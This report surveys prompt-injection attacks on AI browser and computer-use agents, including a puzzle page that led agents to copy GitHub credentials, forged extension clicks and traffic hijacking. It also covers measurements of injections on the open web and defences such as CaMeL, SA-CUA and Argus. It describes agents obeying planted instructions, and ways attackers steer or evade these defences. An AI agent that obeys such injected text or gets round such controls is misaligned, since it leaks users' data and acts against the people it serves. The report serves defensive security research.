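LayerX tested an attack that needs only a web page, and it worked on all six products tested. The page contained a puzzle, which the user asked the agent to solve. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, which taught the agent that normal rules didn't apply. The final step sent the agent to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Because the user was signed in, the agent could open the repository. It copied login credentials from a file and gave them to the attacker.

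| Product | Date of LayerX's report to the company | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | October 20, 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension (Anthropic) | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

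Five of the six reports went out about eight months before the attack became public, so the results may be a poor guide to how the same products behaved in June. LayerX doesn't give the model versions or the number of runs. It claims that the method can make an agent carry out any command, including installing malware, but the demonstration covers only one action, in a test repository with the credentials in a plain text file.

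LayerX thinks the agents came to believe they were in a game and stopped applying real-world safety rules. A simpler explanation is that the user had asked the agents to win, and copying the text was the next step towards winning. Injections close to the user's aim also worked best in StakeBench. To tell the two explanations apart, LayerX would have had to test a puzzle with the same last step but no wrong answers.

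It mainly recommends that agents ask the user before reading data from a site where the user is signed in. That would probably work better here than in the attacks on coding agents, where the harmful command looked like part of the job. Most people would be suspicious if an agent playing a puzzle asked to copy data from their employer's repository. But the request would have to name the site the agent had reached, because the link in the puzzle didn't show where it led.

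### Claude for Chrome: a forged click

Manifold Security, which also published the attack through hidden comments in Azure DevOps, made the second disclosure in July 2026. It found that other browser extensions, which are small programs users add to their browsers, could start tasks in Claude for Chrome without any misleading text. Anthropic's extension starts a task when someone clicks a certain button on claude.ai, but it didn't check whether a person or a program had made the click.

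In May, after a similar flaw called ClaudeBleed, Anthropic restricted outside callers to nine tasks with fixed prompts, so the attacker can't choose the wording of the task. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google Doc and its comments. By default, Claude shows an approval box before it reads anything, but if the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs without approval. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

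An extension can make Claude read these accounts only if it has permission to run code on claude.ai, and the attack is silent only if the user has turned off approvals. The claim in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) that any installed extension can do this quietly is therefore too broad. Manifold demonstrated the forged click by running a few lines of code in the browser's developer console. A real attacker would also need a way to collect what Claude had read.

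Manifold reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News unpacked the version of the extension that Anthropic released on July 7 and found that the click still worked. There was no fix as of July 14.

Manifold also found that the extension reads its permission mode from the web address of its side panel, so a suitable address can switch off approvals. At present, only the extension can build that address. Anthropic closed this report too, saying the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Manifold worries that a future bug could let an attacker combine the two flaws.

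Manifold's label for the forged click, indirect prompt injection, fits poorly because Anthropic, not an attacker, wrote the prompt that Claude read, and another program pressed the button. The attack worked the same way with Opus, Sonnet and Fable. Training a model to resist injections wouldn't stop it, because the request reaches the model as if it came from the user.

An earlier flaw in the same extension, called ShadowPrompt, was more dangerous in one respect, because a website could exploit it without a rogue extension. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker could read private documents and send emails as the victim. The cause was a bug in a third-party component that ran on a web address the extension trusted. Version 1.0.41, which Anthropic released on January 15, 2026, and later versions are not affected.

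### BragJack: an attack that starts inside the browser

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed BragJack, which also depends on a malicious extension. It worked on the AI assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon and on Claude's Chrome extension. The malicious extension interferes with the browser's traffic to give the assistant a complete set of instructions (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*).

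In the demonstrations, Weizman read local files and browsing history, took screenshots, used the camera and microphone, and had an assistant summarise the user's emails and send them out. The effects varied by product, and The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports access to files, sensors and browser data in only some of the demonstrations.

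The companies responded better than they did to BioShocking. Google and Microsoft issued patches, and other companies paid bounties totaling more than $20,000.

BragJack and the forged click require the attacker to first get a malicious extension onto the user's machine or take over one already there, while BioShocking needs only a visit to a web page and a request to the agent. An extension with broad permissions can do a lot of damage without an AI assistant, but the assistant can give the attacker access to things the extension can't reach, such as local files.

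The defences differ too. A browser maker can stop extensions from tampering with the assistant, and once it closes a particular route, that route stays closed whatever the model does. The meaning of "fixed" is less clear for BioShocking. OpenAI may have blocked one kind of game, or it may have made Atlas ask before opening signed-in accounts, which would also protect against many other attacks.

### Counting injections on the open web

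All of these are demonstrations by researchers. To find out what other people have planted, several teams have searched real web pages and email.

The most detailed count of injections on the open web is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), by researchers at the German information security centre CISPA and elsewhere. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

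The search produced 27,860 matches, but many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers sorted similar matches into groups, inspected examples by hand and reviewed the unclear cases one at a time. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

They also found 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. These extra cases help show what injections look like but not how common they are, because the researchers retrieved only results that matched their search phrases.

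The true number is higher because the search missed injections in images, in unfamiliar wording, in most languages other than English, and on pages behind a login. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and give the archive a clean page.

But page counts can exaggerate how many people are doing this. One common template appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Across the whole collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

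#### Who planted them, and why

In the Common Crawl sample, the site's operator had planted 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that outside contributors had placed on a site, such as job advertisements. The remaining 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users. RedTeamCUA and StakeBench mostly test this last case, in which a stranger plants text on a legitimate site.

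The next table covers all 15,387 injections. Some have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material from being reused | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the agent's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
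| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Data theft features in most of the benchmarks and disclosures but barely appears among the injections found on the open web. Of the 13 injections in the last row, nine are written only to make the system reveal its standing instructions, and four to extract other secrets. The first row includes 157 injections that contain commands, some of which would delete files or databases if an agent ran them.

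Many of the others are attempts by site owners to keep AI companies from copying their work. The 15,387 include injections with very different aims, such as stealing a password or stopping a crawler from training on an artist's biography.

Nearly nine in ten injections are invisible to human visitors. About half are in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before the page. An agent that works from screenshots would never receive those, and neither would many agents that read a page's code. Only 236 injections were visible when the researchers loaded the pages.

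They tend to last, too. Of the pages with older copies in the Internet Archive, 66% already had an injection a year earlier.

#### Whether models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page containing the injection. They presented every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and checked by hand whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising.

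Models followed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page had been reduced to plain text and 1.1% when the model received the page's code. The researchers think plain text removes clues that the instruction doesn't belong, such as styling that hides a passage. Small models followed the instructions most often, at 8% on plain text. Closed models, such as the GPT models, did so in only five of 800 runs.

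Some of the low rates reflect failed runs rather than resistance to injections. When the model was given the page's code, 20% of runs ended in an error because the page was too long for it. In six runs, the model pointed out the injected instruction but still followed it.

The models in this test only wrote summaries and did not act as browser agents, so obeying an injection usually meant something like answering in German. The experiment can't show whether an agent with access to the user's accounts would have taken a harmful action. The researchers drew the 100 injections at random, so few if any would have been aimed at theft.

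### Google, Unit 42 and Microsoft

In April 2026, Google reported on its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage was out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests to leave a site alone, or guidance on how to summarise it. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and these were mostly crude. Google found no sign that attackers were making widespread use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

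Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, which makes the rise hard to interpret. An increase from 25 to 33 would also be 32%, and could easily be chance.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's report and one from the security company Forcepoint, and described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. These traps are still rare, at one page in 124,000.

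Security companies have found more serious cases. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. In March 2026, its *Fooling AI Agents* described a page advertising military glasses with a fake discount and invented comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to make an AI ad checker approve the ad. Unit 42 calls this the first reported case of its kind and says that attackers are actively using indirect injection. But it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in use.

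At the top of its article, Unit 42 also asks AI agents not to follow the commands quoted below. This request is itself a third-party instruction to agents placed in a web page, but it is meant to protect them.

Microsoft (2026) found a different method in February, while studying links to AI assistants in email traffic. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides requesting a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, which could bias the assistant's later recommendations. In 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Free tools for making the buttons were already available.

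Clicking the button sends the prompt to the assistant as the user's own message, so a probe that inspects only tool results would miss it, just as it would miss pasted text.

Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a biased recommendation is invented. Microsoft doesn't report how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their advice because of it.

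### Planted, read and acted on

An injection does harm only if an agent reads it and then acts on it. Searches of the web measure how many injections have been planted, which is easier to count than how many are read or acted on.

| Source | Planted | Read by agents in use | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 | Not measured | 81 of 5,200 test summaries; no agents tested |
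| Google | Found, but no total given | Not measured | Not measured |
| Microsoft | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Not measured | Varied by assistant; no count |

An agent opening random pages from the October archive would encounter a confirmed injection about once every 124,000 pages. If it obeyed 1.6% of them, it would follow one about once every eight million pages, and most of the instructions it followed would be harmless.

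Real agents don't choose pages at random. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, which would lower the risk for an agent that mostly visits those. But job listings and shopping sites had relatively high rates even among popular sites, and people send agents to them. An attacker can also put one injection on a page that thousands of agents will read, and the count would rise by only one page however many agents obeyed it.

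Researchers can measure agents' actions more easily when they plant the injection themselves. Tenet Security, for example, could count the organisations whose coding agents ran its harmless test package, but this was not a real attack.

None of the three studies in the table documents a person or company that lost something because an agent obeyed an injection on the open web. *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also describes the harm from BioShocking as only potential.

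This is weak evidence that nobody has been harmed. The studies examined web pages and links, so they would not have found victims even if there were many. Victims may not know what happened either, since the agent's answer can look normal.

Better data may already exist. Microsoft published a search that companies can run on their own records to see which employees clicked the links it describes. Adding up the results across companies would show roughly how many assistants received the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections on 18 hosts that act as bot traps. Some contain requests for any AI agent to contact a particular address, and the owners of those addresses could count how many agents did.

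## Limits placed outside the model

Training makes models harder to mislead, and probes and action classifiers catch some of the remaining attacks, but an injection can still get through. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers defeated defences that had looked strong in fixed tests.

Another approach assumes that an injection may steer the model and limits what its tool calls can do when that happens. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. If the harness fixes the recipient before the agent opens the calendar, nothing written in the calendar can make the agent send the schedule to anyone else.

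### Fixing the plan before reading the data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a framework that separates an agent's control flow (which actions it takes, and in what order) from its data flow (the values those actions use). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. If an injection changes a recipient's address, the policy can stop the agent from sending private data there.

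CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents call simulated tools for work such as email and banking. The agents completed about as many tasks with CaMeL as without it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle with varying strictness.

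| Design | How it limits an injection |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual model | A privileged model calls the tools, and a quarantined model reads untrusted data |
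| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before it runs on untrusted data, as in CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes text that is no longer needed, such as the user's request, before the model replies |

All six deliberately make the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and therefore recommend building agents that can do less.

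### Why clicks are harder to limit than named tools

A policy can limit an email tool to one address because each call includes a recipient field. Clicks are harder to restrict because they contain only coordinates, so the policy has to rely on the screen to determine what a click would do, and some of the screen's content may come from third parties.

The agent's next click also depends on what the screen shows, but CaMeL's planning model must never see untrusted content, so it can't look.

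*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) gets around this by having the planning model write every step in advance, with a branch for each thing the screen might show. While the plan runs, a quarantined model reads the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The answer determines which branch runs next, but nothing on the screen can add a step to the plan.

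These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan consists of fallbacks that never run. The restriction also makes the agent much less capable. On 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it, a single plan succeeded 28% of the time. The headline figure of 57% counts a task as completed if any of five plans worked, which helps a user only if something can pick out the right plan.

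An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, the agent may click an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, even though the plan reserved that click for real notices. They tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but neither reliably stopped the attacks.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent see the screen again but covers the untrusted parts. The website's owner labels the areas that outsiders can write in, such as reviews and comments. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a covered area, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to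 1.84 times the cost. None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded.

This works well if website owners supply accurate labels, but most have no reason to do so yet. So Nikolić and colleagues also had a language model infer the labels, and reported high agreement with human labels on three sites. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, published in October 2026, tested the same method on more pages and found that it left 37% to 44% of untrusted free text uncovered, depending on the model.

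### SA-CUA: covering the screen and checking values

The system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, called SA-CUA, covers everything by default and then uncovers what it can trust. A mistake in the labels is then more likely to hide a useful button than to reveal an injection. SA-CUA works in six steps:

1. A classifier checks whether the user's request describes the values the agent will need. If the request is only "follow the instructions on screen", the user has to be more specific.
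2. SA-CUA covers the screen, then uncovers the parts that outsiders can't change, such as menus and toolbars. It finds them with rules that apply to the accessibility tree, an outline of the screen's contents that software also provides for screen readers.
3. The planning model sees only the uncovered parts and proposes an action.
4. If the planning model needs something from a covered part, it asks a quarantined model. The answer must have a set type, such as a web address or a package name, and the planning model receives a reference to the answer without seeing it.
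5. Before the planning model can read that value or use it in a consequential action, SA-CUA has to endorse it. It works out the expected value from trusted sources, without looking at the one on the screen, and then compares the two by fixed rules.
6. A policy gate checks each call before it runs. It refuses clicks and typing in covered areas, and it refuses to fetch an untrusted address unless the site is on an approved list.

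A language model writes the rules for step 2 in advance. It works from a version of the tree that shows the length of each piece of text but not the words, so an injection can't influence which rules it proposes. A final check reads the words but can only remove rules.

Step 5 is the main advance over the earlier systems. Restricting answers to a set type blocks written instructions, but it doesn't block the name of a malicious repository, which has the same type as the real one. In one test, a user asked the agent to install a text-editor plugin mentioned in a forum thread, and the thread gave an address with one letter changed in the owner's name. SA-CUA compared this address with the results of a GitHub search based on the user's request, found that they differed, and installed the real plugin.

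#### The tests and their results

Researchers at the University of Tübingen ran SA-CUA on an Ubuntu virtual machine with the Thunderbird email program and their own copies of a forum, GitLab, ownCloud and Rocket.Chat. Scripts checked the final state of the machine and the websites.

An injection appeared in 185 tasks. In the 42 based on WASP, the agent could finish without reading the injection. In the 65 based on RedTeamCUA, the injection was mixed in with steps the agent needed. In the other 78, which were new, the injection replaced a value the task required, such as a colleague's email address. Another 135 tasks had no injection and measured only usefulness.

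The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Luna, which ran each task once. "CaMeL version" is the Tübingen team's adaptation of the system that Foerster and colleagues built.

| Tasks | ASR, unprotected | ASR, SA-CUA | Completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL version | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on WASP | 7.1% | 0% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Based on RedTeamCUA | 38.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
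| Replaced value | 38.5% | 0% | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld, no injection | – | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Ten websites, no injection | – | – | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

With the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded in at least one of three runs on 4.8%, 46.2% and 43.6% of the tasks in the three sets. No attacks succeeded against SA-CUA or the CaMeL version, but the CaMeL version completed so few tasks that it often can't have got far enough for an attack to matter.

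The last two rows best show how much SA-CUA reduces task completion. The team designed its checks around the kinds of task in the attack tests, where a trusted source usually held the right value. Other researchers wrote the tasks without injections, and on these SA-CUA made GPT-5.6-Luna fail a third of the OSWorld tasks it would otherwise have completed and nearly half of those on the ten websites. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a shop, and the account number appears only on an untrusted page. SA-CUA has nothing to check the number against, so it can't make the payment.

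Long email tasks were also difficult. SA-CUA completed 36% of the Thunderbird tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 8% with Qwen3.8-27B. It used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent on successful tasks, or 4.2 times as many after applying the discount for repeated text.

Covering the screen provides most of the protection. When the team removed the endorsement tools and the policy gate, only one of the 65 RedTeamCUA attacks and three of the 78 replaced-value attacks succeeded against Qwen3.8-27B. The agent completed 98.5% of the RedTeamCUA tasks, up from 80%, but it did worse on every other set because it could no longer uncover the controls it needed.

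The zero ASR is better grounded than a zero from a model that happened to refuse, because the planning model never saw the injected instructions. It still depends on the labels being correct and the trusted sources being safe. On 160 hand-labelled screens, SA-CUA covered all of the roughly 6,500 pieces of untrusted free text, but also 62% of the trusted elements. It treats GitHub as a trusted source even though anyone can publish there. The tests used fixed injections, so they don't show what an attacker could do by studying the endorsement step.

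The team also ran ten of the hardest attack tasks on Claude models with Anthropic's standard safeguards and without SA-CUA. Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed every task, while attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded twice. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, since zero successful attacks in ten is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 26%. The result still raises the question of how much usefulness to give up for SA-CUA's protection when a strong model may resist most attacks without it.

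### Rules in the operating system

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, a system that places limits on these calls. Argus doesn't need to interpret the injection or know which tool the agent used, because deleting a file requires the same kind of system call however the attacker words the instruction.

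Argus first lists the files and hosts named in the user's request and what the user wants done to each. It adds standing permissions, such as access to common package registries. It then pauses any operation that could affect something outside the task until a rule or a separate language model approves it.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in `~/proj`, and an injection in a file leads the agent to try to upload the user's cloud credentials.

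| Operation | What Argus checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in `~/proj` | The file is in the project folder | Allowed |
| Download a package from pypi.org | The registry is on the approved list, and the program has read no secrets | Allowed |
| Send data to an unknown host | The host is neither in the request nor on the list, and the program holds data from a credentials file | Blocked |

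Argus ends only the program that tried to send the data, so the agent sees a failed command and can continue fixing the test. If the same program had tried to contact pypi.org, which is on the approved list, the language model would still have had to approve the connection because the program had received secret data.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on an agent that works through shell commands, running each of 126 attack scenarios five times. The rates below are scenario-level and exclude 15 attacks that tried to shut down Argus, all of which failed.

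| Model | ASR without Argus | ASR with Argus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% |

The published rate for GPT-5.1 with Argus is 38.9%, but it includes those 15 attacks, which the rate without Argus excludes. When they are excluded, the results for each attack type give a rate of 44.1%, which is comparable with the other figures.

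Argus reduces the agents' usefulness very little, since they completed at least 96% of their tasks with or without it, but it protects them much less than SA-CUA does. With GPT-5.1, it stopped all the attacks that tried to run a command from a document or leak information from build logs, but 28 of 45 attacks through files, search results and web pages succeeded. The harmful operations in those attacks looked like ordinary work. Of six attacks aimed at Argus's own rules, three succeeded on every model except Opus 4.7.

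Kashyap and colleagues also tested CaMeL with GPT-5.1. It stopped 54.8% of the attacks, compared with 61.1% for Argus, and the agent completed 77% of its tasks. CaMeL stopped a much larger share of attacks on AgentDojo. One possible reason is that some of the attacks in this test are in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts. Another is that shell commands and clicks give a policy much less information than named tools do.

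Argus can't replace SA-CUA for agents that work through a browser. When an agent clicks "Buy", kernel-level monitoring can detect that the browser is exchanging data with a shop, but not which button the agent pressed.

### Allow, review or block

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) put the limit at the tool call instead. In May, they tested OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, with real email and chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all of which the researchers controlled. They made 169 attacks through channels such as email, documents, code repositories and group chats.

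Their defence first scans incoming text for typical injection phrases. A gate then inspects each tool call and its arguments and either allows it, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. For example, the gate can allow a shell command that lists local files but may hold one that reads a secret. Zhao and colleagues added seven rules for this setup, covering resources such as the wallet's recovery material.

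The defence cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex from 27.2% to zero. On a separate benchmark of 123 harmless tasks, the gate held eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

Zhao and colleagues caution that they wrote the rules for the attacks in their own test and tried the defence with only one model. The result of zero also includes attacks that the gate sent for review as stopped, so in practice it depends on a person refusing them. The gate interrupted 1% of calls, but if the nine interruptions fell in nine different tasks, they affected about 7% of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agent completed with the gate on.

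Correcting how messages are labelled would be a simpler remedy for some of the attacks. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded on all five models tested because OpenClaw passed other group members' messages to the model with the role "user", as if its own user had written them. Changing that label wouldn't prevent every attack, but it would fix an obvious mistake with no downside for the user.

### Lost usefulness

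SA-CUA's results show that a strong limit can make an agent fail many more tasks, and most users rarely encounter an injection. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an injection like those in the RedTeamCUA tests. Without SA-CUA, GPT-5.6-Luna would follow 38.5% of these injections, or about 0.4 per 1,000 tasks. With SA-CUA, it would fail 194 more tasks per 1,000 if they resembled the OSWorld tasks, and 424 more if they resembled those on the ten websites. The protection would be worthwhile only if a successful attack harmed the user about 500 to 1,100 times as much as an unfinished task.

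That is plausible for an agent that can pay invoices, but not for one that looks up opening hours. The threshold would be higher still for a model that resists more injections. The calculation supports applying strict limits only to some agents, depending on what they can reach.

Users can also reduce the loss by naming exact values in their requests, such as the package and version to install. In the RedTeamCUA tests, GPT-5.6-Luna with SA-CUA completed every task in which the user did this, compared with 61.5% of tasks in which the user only described what was needed.

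### Policies that someone must write

The rules that limit an agent take work to write. Zhao and colleagues wrote their rules for one machine. SA-CUA needs a list of trusted websites and contacts, and its developers had to write special code to find the controls in some applications. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 labelling rules for each real website. Rules that are too loose let attacks through, and users may switch off rules that are too strict. Asking the user to approve each doubtful call instead would bring back the problems with approval prompts.

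Software can take over some of this work. SA-CUA's language model writes the labelling rules for a type of page once, and later tasks reuse them. Writing the rules costs less than a fifth as much as a single task. Argus takes its permissions from the user's request and discards any file or host that doesn't appear there word for word.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a second model, which does not see the web pages or emails the agent has read, to compare each tool call with the user's request. This reduced the attack success rate to 0.65% and lowered task completion by only 1.45%. However, the attacks were handwritten and fixed. Also, when the second model flags a call, the agent's revised call runs without another check.

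Automation also brings back some of the uncertainty that external limits were supposed to remove. Argus relies on a language model for cases its rules don't settle, and with GLM-5.2 it raised false alarms in 28% of harmless runs. Fixed rules are still preferable for the most dangerous actions, where a few handwritten rules can cover many cases. For example, a company can forbid an agent to read its password files without predicting every task the agent might do.

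### Harm within permitted actions

An injection can also do damage without any forbidden call. In the schedule example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that text in the calendar can't change who receives the email but can change what it says, so the boss might miss a meeting. Argus similarly doesn't protect against wrong content in a file the user asked the agent to edit. SA-CUA doesn't guarantee confidentiality, so the agent could still reveal private information in a public post.

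Endorsement closes part of this gap by checking the values that go into permitted actions, but some values have no independent source to check against. If a user asks an agent to buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence of whether it does. A human shopper would face the same uncertainty, and no security policy can ensure that the description is true.

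The limits still make the possible harm smaller and easier to predict. In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Without limits, an injection in one file could make the agent send other private files to a stranger. With the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so an injection can at most get its own file included among the invoices. An attacker could do the same by sending a fake invoice, which accounts departments already have to guard against.
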